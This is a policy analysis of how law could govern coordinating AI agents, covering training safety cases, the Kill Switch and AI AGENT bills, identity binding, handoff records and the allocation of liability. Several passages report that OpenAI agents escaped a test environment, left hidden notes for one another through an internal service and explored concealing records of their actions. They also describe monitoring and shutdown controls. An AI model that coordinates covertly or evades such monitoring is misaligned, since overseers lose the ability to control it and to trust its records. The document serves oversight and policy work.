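A law with a training compute threshold can cover a model before anyone outside the company uses it. But the threshold doesn't account for how many copies of the model work together. A developer could run 5,000 agents on a model just below the threshold and have no duties under the law, while a competitor running one agent on a model just above it would have all of them.

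A trigger based on agents' access would track the danger most closely, but lawmakers would have to define access carefully. OpenAI believed that the agents in its July evaluation were isolated, so a trigger based on the access it meant to give them would have failed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used a better test after the attack, pausing its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. OpenAI's monitoring rules consider both capability and tool use. They apply to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, during training and evaluations that involve tools. A law could likewise use compute or capability to decide which developers it binds, and tool use to decide when their duties start.

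To show compliance, a developer could keep a register of its internal deployments that records how many agents it ran, which tools they had and how they could communicate. It could also keep the results of a safety review at each stage. OpenAI says it now requires such a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

These duties would burden ordinary experiments, including those meant to make AI safer, and researchers will object. OpenAI said that its stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A university would find this harder to afford. Lawmakers could exempt small experiments in isolated environments, but they would need proof of the isolation.

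The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would cover developers' internal use of frontier models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in committee. This power would let the government intervene in an emergency, but it would not require every developer to check how its agents behave together.

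### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and that the debate about applying them to frontier AI is still new.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models gain new abilities as they improve, which makes the models harder to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

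Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, describes a procedure for reviewing AI training runs. The training team argues that its methods won't teach the model to misbehave, that the environment will contain it, and that monitors will catch what the other measures miss. Another employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. The company must also keep tamper-proof records of agents' interactions in training, evaluation and internal use. After a serious incident, it must notify affected outsiders promptly and eventually publish its findings.

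A safety case could cover coordination between agents. Suppose a developer wants to train 2,000 agents at once and claims that they can't organise themselves. The developer might argue that the agents share no service where they could leave messages, that a monitor would detect any messages they did leave, and that staff could stop the run before the agents did any harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as an inventory of shared services or a timed shutdown test. A reviewer writing a good dissenting report would check whether the inventory was complete. In May 2026, such a check might have helped OpenAI find the internal service where its agents were leaving notes for one another.

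OpenAI has since put parts of this into practice. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes its Control Room system, which gives every research task an identifier and requires the software running a model to get permission before producing each output. A task's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

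These are still one company's own rules, and its own executives decide whether the argument is good enough. Outside assessors provide some check. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo, for example, can't publish a finding based on what employees told it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo will test four claims about whether models subvert their developers, and none of the four mentions agents coordinating with one another.

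In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz also worries that the guidelines tend to list known risks, and he wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts would matter a great deal for groups of agents, because a developer would have to investigate an unauthorised message board when it first appeared, before any agent had attacked anybody.

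A legal duty would apply to developers of frontier models before they started or resumed a large training run, but someone would have to judge their argument that their safeguards are adequate. Letting developers judge their own arguments would reduce the duty to little more than paperwork. A regulator would need expertise that few governments have, and its confident approval of a bad argument could make everyone less careful. A company that stops training alone can also lose ground to rivals. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI now wants common rules that require developers to prove their safeguards adequate before passing agreed limits, but it has not defined the first limit.

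### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. They cited the Hugging Face attack, but the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It would bind a company that offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to stop a system, cut off its users and shut it down, and could order them to take these steps in an emergency. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

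A company would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. Reportable incidents include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage also counts. A group of agents could meet any of these definitions, but if agents from three developers together caused $150 million in damage, the bill has no rule for deciding whose system caused it.

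The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill would preserve forensic records, but the bill's text requires a company to preserve a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and telemetry (data recorded while it runs) only after an emergency order. The bill itself would not stop a company from deleting agents' messages between discovering an incident and receiving an order. A company could delete them by accident, as happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's guidelines are stricter because they require records from the start.

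The bill probably would not have covered the July attack. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems not offered to third parties. A lawyer could argue that the attack was no longer part of a test once the agents had left the test environment, but the bill still would not cover OpenAI's research model, which was unreleased. The bill also does not require anyone to approve a training run.

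Supporters argue that the government needs a proper shutdown power because it has already had to improvise one. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend some access to two models, and the bill's sponsors say export control law fitted "awkwardly", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Opponents can reply that one official could disable a model that thousands of other companies' agents depend on, possibly while they are working. The bill would require DHS to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

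As of 26 November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027; otherwise its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the next Congress and Lieu will join the House leadership, so the bill's prospects may improve. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and he could veto the bill.

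## How could duties in deployment be extended to coordination between agents?

Once an agent is in use, the company running it can find out which other agents it deals with, which its developer could not know in advance. Most proposals for this stage would therefore require companies to identify their agents and record the exchanges between them. Companies could also investigate failures jointly, test their agents together, follow stricter rules for the most autonomous agents, or divide losses differently.

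### Tying an agent to an answerable party

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues, uses the term "identity binding" for linking an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. An issuer could check that the manufacturer in the castings example is a real company and give it a digital certificate. The manufacturer would use the certificate to sign a credential for each agent it runs. When its purchasing agent contacted Y's freight agent, Y's software would verify the signature and check with the issuer that the certificate was still valid. Y would then know whom to contact in a dispute, even if the manufacturer had since switched the agent off.

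Srinivasan wants a standard that makes each agent traceable to its developer. In the castings example, that would give Y the name of the developer, X, although the manufacturer ordered the truck. A claimant may need both names, because a developer can be at fault for a bad design and an operator for careless supervision. Nugteren suggests that outside certifiers could also verify which tools an agent can use, how autonomous it is and how it handles data.

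A permanent identifier could let companies track a customer through every shop her agent visits. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsors a bill on agents, compares identifying them to putting licence plates on cars, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. Other drivers can see a plate but usually can't look up the owner, which suggests a way to protect privacy. An agent could use a different identifier in each shop, and the issuer could reveal the customer's name only after a justified request. But the issuer would then hold a lot of sensitive information.

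People can also evade the rule by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or by operating from abroad. Lawmakers could respond by regulating the company that receives the request. That company might have to refuse orders from unidentified agents, much as a bank must check who its customers are. Anonymous agents would then be less useful for buying things, though this requirement wouldn't stop an agent that hacks into a system.

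Under singular governance, a company can issue identities to all its agents. Under federated governance, a marketplace can enforce an identity requirement by making it a condition of entry. In open environments, a government could enforce the requirement only against companies within its reach, and companies would first need an issuer they all trusted.

### Delegating authority and taking it back

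Suppose the manufacturer authorises X's agent to spend up to $5,000 on freight before Friday. X's agent could give Y's agent a narrower permission, to book one truck that day, and Y's agent could give Z's agent permission only to supply a quote. If each permission refers to the previous one and can't exceed it, anyone in the chain can check that the authority came from the manufacturer.

The manufacturer could invalidate all three permissions by cancelling the first, but this works only if the agents check their permissions again. In the server purchase that Reid and colleagues describe, the agent missed the buyer's lower spending limit because it had checked its authority only at the start. A law could require a check immediately before an agent spends money or shares data. For mistakes that still happen, Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", ways to undo an agent's actions. For example,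 a carrier might allow free cancellation for ten minutes.

A company can enforce these checks on its own agents, and a marketplace can build them into its booking system. But in an open environment, Y might not check whether the manufacturer had cancelled a permission. The law could give Y a reason to check by making it bear the loss from any booking it accepted under a cancelled permission.

### A record at each handoff

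Srinivasan would require companies to record at every handoff which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. A court would probably also want to know who operated the agent, what authority it had, when it acted and which earlier step led it to act.

Part of the technology needed to extend these duties already exists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for tracing what software does, can give a task one number that follows it from program to program. Srinivasan explains that its conventions for agents standardise how to trace their actions, tool calls and decision points. NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity describes how existing identity standards could be adapted for multi-agent systems. Companies need both tracing and identity to establish what each agent did and who is responsible for it.

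A short record for the castings might look like this.

| Field | Manufacturer to X's agent | X's agent to Y's agent | Y's agent to Z's agent | Question of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and step | Task 418, step 1 | Task 418, step 2 | Task 418, step 3 | Did this step lead to the loss? |
| Time | Wednesday, 14:02 | Wednesday, 14:03 | Wednesday, 14:04 | Was there time to correct the mistake? |
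| Developer of receiving agent | X | Y | Z | Whose design may be at fault? |
| Operator of receiving agent | Manufacturer | Y | Z | Who should have supervised it? |
| Authority | Spend up to $5,000 | Book one truck for up to $5,000 | Quote only | Did an agent exceed its authority? |
| Instruction | "12 tonnes to the plant by Friday" | "12 tonnes to the plant, urgent" | "12 tonnes to the plant, five-day class" | Where did the meaning change? |
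| Result returned | "Truck booked" | "Booked, urgent service, $3,800" | "$3,800" | Could the sender have noticed the mistake? |

The instructions show that X's agent knew about the Friday deadline but didn't pass it on, and that Y's agent then chose the five-day service without asking. Z's agent priced what Y's agent had requested, so Z is probably not at fault. The results show that nobody told X's agent when the castings would arrive. If Y's confirmation had listed Wednesday as the arrival day, the case against X would be stronger, because its agent could have noticed the problem and cancelled. A court would still have to decide whether X or Y should have prevented the misunderstanding, but it wouldn't need to search three companies' complete logs.

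Companies will object that such records contain trade secrets, such as Z's prices, and rival carriers that swapped logs might break competition law. Each company could therefore keep its own records and give the others only a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if the record were altered. In a dispute, a court could obtain the records and use the hashes to check whether anyone had changed them since the hashes were shared. Records of personal data create a separate risk, so Nugteren would make their detail and retention period proportional to the risk of the task.

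Ordinary software should write these records, because an agent might falsify them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that ten members of the House of Representatives, in a September letter urging Congress to act on AI, cited the finding that OpenAI's agents had explored ways to conceal records of their actions.

Storing records of handoffs between agents would cost little. If a company's agents made 10,000 handoffs a day and each record took up 5 kilobytes, a year's records would total about 18 gigabytes. A small firm would probably spend more on connecting its systems, securing the records and answering requests for them. Lawmakers could exempt low-value tasks to reduce this burden. Exempting every small firm would be riskier, because one missing record can hide where an instruction changed.

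Records also help only if people can read them. Nugteren warns that agents increasingly communicate through learned representations, sometimes called "neuralese", which human auditors may not be able to interpret. A law could require a readable instruction at every handoff between companies, but it would be hard to check that the text contained everything the agents had told each other.

A company can log every handoff between its own agents, and a marketplace can keep the records for all its members. On the open internet, a regulator could require X to record what its agent sent and received, even if Y was abroad and kept no records. X's record alone would still show that its agent had left out the date.

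### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require some of these practices for agents that people use on large online platforms. He released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The draft covers consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million U.S. customers or subscribers (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). These platforms would have to let users act through an agent of their choice, on the same terms as if they were acting themselves. Companies would have to register with the FTC before offering these "custodial user agents".

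Under the bill summarized in *AI AGENT Act*, from the office of Senator Mark Warner, agents would owe their users "fiduciary-like" duties, meaning duties that resemble a trustee's. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, and would have to keep real-time records that the user could request. Terms of service could not waive these duties.

The draft would also bar an agent from transferring a user's authority to another company's agent without her "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and the second agent would owe her the same duties. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) lists this ban among the main prohibitions. For example, a shopping agent would need a customer's specific permission before letting another company's delivery agent charge her card, so a general instruction to "use whatever services you need" would probably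 not be enough.

This clause doesn't appear to restrict an orchestrator that passes authority to other agents run by the same company, or an agent that only asks another for information. The bill also wouldn't cover the castings, because X's agent found Y's agent in a directory, not on a large consumer platform. Under the record-keeping duty, a user could request her records or have them deleted, but the draft gives no such access to someone else whom the agents harmed.

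According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill doesn't address when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. For example, if a user asks for "a good hotel in New York", the agent might book a far more expensive one than she expected. The firm also notes that the bill gives agents a separate way to access a platform, but doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as though they were the user. Companies could use such agents to avoid registration.

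Another objection is that the bill comes too early. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* observes that the prerequisites for the bill's framework are not yet in place. Its timetable could make this worse. Platforms would have to document their interfaces for agents within 120 days of enactment, but NIST would have 180 days to identify technical standards and the FTC a year to issue regulations. A platform might have to redesign an interface it had just built. Congress could avoid this by starting the platforms' deadline only when the standards are ready.

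The bill relies on federated governance, since platforms could refuse access to unregistered agents. Warner was the only sponsor, and the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Senate record of its introduction. The committee does not appear to have acted on it by early December.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026. The bill would direct NIST to write standards for managing the AI agents on an organisation's network (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Under those standards, the organisation would keep an inventory of its agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time and be able to cut off their "access, actions, and interactions".

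The bill would give NIST a year to write the standards, which should also cover tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply the safeguards when they buy and deploy agents, but the standards would be voluntary for most other organisations. Gottheimer therefore exaggerates when he says the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country".

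The bill covers interaction between agents, but mainly from within one organisation's network. If the manufacturer were a federal contractor, its inventory would include X's purchasing agent, and the manufacturer could stop that agent from dealing with unrecognised agents. That would have prevented the late delivery, but it would also have stopped the agent from finding a new freight company in an afternoon. Y's agent would not have appeared in the inventory because it ran on Y's network.

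An inventory alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either, because OpenAI already knew which agents it was running but had missed the channel they were using. NIST could write a standard for detecting such channels, since the bill covers agents' interactions. Some supporters of the bill have a commercial interest in how NIST writes the standards. Infoblox, for example, sells services based on the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and wants agent discovery to build on that system.

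The bill would work best where one organization governs all the agents. A contractor could also write the standards into agreements with its suppliers, but neither the organization nor the contractor could impose them on an unknown agent on the open internet. House Republicans have since proposed a narrower measure for federal civilian systems, the AI INSIGHT Act. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that under the act, the cybersecurity agency CISA would help agencies see which agents are on their networks, limit those agents' access and shut them off if necessary.

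No vote on the Stop Rogue AI Act had been reported by early December. Like Warner's bill and the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but says that divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

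### Investigating an incident together

Nugteren wants the European Commission and its AI Office to explain when companies should investigate an incident jointly, what information they must share, and how the AI Office would coordinate a cross-border inquiry. She proposes testing public disclosure of the findings in voluntary pilots before writing rules on it.

In the flooded flat example, X might report the burst pipe along with the task number. The authority could use the handoff records to identify Y and Z, then order each company to preserve and supply its records for that task. Putting the records in order would show that "vacant" meant an empty flat to X's agent but a flat with drained pipes to Y's. X's report alone might show only that its agent had correctly marked the flat as vacant. Once it knew of the mismatch, the authority could warn Y's other customers before the next frost.

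Companies may withhold information because they fear that a claimant will use it against them. American air accident investigators face the same problem. They let airlines and manufacturers take part in an investigation, and the law bars claimants from using the final report as evidence in a damages case. A November bill in the House, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a similar board for major cyber incidents, including some involving AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would have no regulatory powers and that its findings would not make anyone liable.

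Such a board could combine several companies' logs after an attack, but its remit would not cover the burst pipe. Congress would also have to distinguish the board's conclusions from the records behind them. Protecting the conclusions encourages companies to speak openly, but an injured person could be left without evidence if courts could not obtain the logs.

A company can investigate its own agents without any new law. A marketplace can require members to preserve and hand over logs as a condition of entry. In open environments, only a public authority could compel several companies to cooperate, and it would need help from abroad if one of them was foreign. The duty to investigate should probably cover only serious incidents, since investigating every minor one, such as a late delivery, would soon cost more than the losses.

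### Shared test environments

Developers can't test every combination of agents, but companies can concentrate on those in use. Nugteren recommends multi-provider sandboxes, in which agents from different companies interact without real consequences. A neutral host could provide a simulated freight market with invented customers, trucks and payments. X, Y and Z would connect their agents to it from their own servers, so the host would see the agents' messages but not their code or instructions.

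The host could send a hundred orders marked "urgent" and compare the requested delivery dates with the dates booked. It could also cancel a permission halfway through a job to see whether every agent stopped. The companies would repeat the most important tests after a major update. Testing rival carriers' agents together would require extra precautions, because repeated practice against each other might teach them to keep prices high. The host could erase what they had learned before returning them to the real market.

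The EU AI Act already provides for regulatory sandboxes, where a provider can test a system under an authority's supervision. A provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it injures. Authorities could invite several providers to test their systems together on the same terms. Public hosting could make these tests affordable for small firms, which might otherwise have to pay for a simulated market themselves.

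A company can require such tests before connecting agents it has bought, and a marketplace can require them before admitting a new member. The tests are much harder to enforce in open environments, where X's agent might meet a thousand freight agents that had never used the sandbox. X could still tell its agent to prefer agents that had passed.

### High-risk classification by autonomy

Under the EU AI Act, a highly autonomous agent can fall outside the high-risk rules if its purpose isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Yousefi and colleagues proposed a solution in 2025 called the "Risk Jump". According to Nugteren, a highly autonomous system would automatically become high-risk, whatever its purpose.

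Nugteren thinks the principle deserves serious consideration but would treat autonomy as a matter of degree. She would consider how far an agent can act on its own initiative and how sensitive its tools are. An agent that searches the web when asked would score low on both, while a purchasing agent that notices falling stock at night and spends the company's money would score high. If X's agent crossed the threshold, X would owe the Act's high-risk duties, including the analysis of interaction under Article 72.

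She suggests that the Commission could use Article 7, which lets it add to the list of high-risk uses without new legislation. Autonomy is one of the factors Article 7 tells the Commission to consider. But the Commission can add uses only within the areas that Annex III already covers, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and only if they are at least as risky as the uses already listed. Freight booking is not in any of these areas. A threshold that applied regardless of purpose would therefore probably require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

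Companies might also design their systems to stay below a threshold. A provider could split one autonomous agent into five, each with a single tool and little initiative. Regulators would have to assess the five together, much as the Commission proposes for linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose. This would be possible if one company supplied all five, but harder if they came from five companies and connected to each other on their own.

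Compliance could also be expensive, because the duties could cover many ordinary business agents that can spend money and act without prompting. A small firm selling a purchasing agent might have to meet the same requirements as the provider of a recruitment system. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by starting with agents that have both high initiative and access to especially sensitive tools.

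This proposal works in all three tiers when the provider sells its product in the EU, because the duty belongs to the provider of each agent. But it doesn't make anyone responsible for the combination of agents. An authority could require X, Y and Z to analyse their own agents' interactions, and they might reach different conclusions about the same message.

### Three ways to allocate the loss

Srinivasan wants lawmakers to specify who pays when agents from several developers combine without human authorisation. She names three possible rules without choosing among them: joint and several liability, proportional fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility.

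The $100,000 flood shows how each rule changes incentives. As before, Y is 50% at fault, X is 30% at fault, and Z is 20% at fault and insolvent. Suppose a flood like this would happen once a year. X could prevent it for $50,000 a year by making its agent always send a minimum temperature, and Y could prevent it for $20,000 a year by making its agent ask whether the pipes were drained. For simplicity, the table keeps the shares of fault fixed, and X can't recover anything from Y under the presumption.

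| Rule | X pays | Y pays | Neighbour bears | Which fix is worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $37,500 | $62,500 | $0 | Y's |
| Proportional fault | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Y's |
| Presumption against X | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | X's |

Joint and several liability and proportional fault both lead Y to make the cheaper fix, but they affect the choice of partners differently. Under proportional fault, X and Y don't pay Z's share, so they have little reason to avoid a cheap agent from a company with no money or insurance. Under joint and several liability, they have to cover that share, so Y might choose an insured tariff agent, although small suppliers that can't afford insurance would then lose business.

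The presumption makes it easier for the neighbour to choose whom to sue. It also gives X a good reason to keep handoff records, since X may need them to rebut it. But Y would expect to pay nothing, so X would spend $50,000 on a problem that Y could fix for $20,000. Letting X recover from Y the part of the loss that was Y's fault would restore Y's incentive to fix the problem. In a marketplace, X could also make Y promise to fix its agent, but there may be no such agreement when agents meet on the open internet.

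Lawmakers would also have to define "orchestrator". X's agent delegated the heating to Y's agent, but Y's agent chose Z's, so Y may count as an orchestrator too. Two rival pricing agents have no orchestrator. The presumption could be harsh on a volunteer who publishes a free orchestrator that strangers connect to unsafe agents.

Joint and several liability with a right of contribution seems the best of the three rules when the neighbour can identify the companies. The presumption is more useful when she can identify only X. Neither rule is needed under singular governance if one company is responsible for every agent. A marketplace can divide losses among its members by contract, but it can't take away the neighbour's rights. In open environments, courts can apply any of the rules, but only to defendants they can identify and reach.

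Some would leave the choice to the courts, which already know how to apply joint liability and proportional fault. There is a good case for waiting. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues talked to companies in mid-2026 and found that dealings between companies usually still involved a person on one side, so legislators would be writing rules for disputes that have hardly begun. A judge with a real case could see which company had been best placed to prevent the harm, but only if the companies had kept records. Lawmakers could require records of the riskier handoffs now and wait for disputes to arise before changing who pays.
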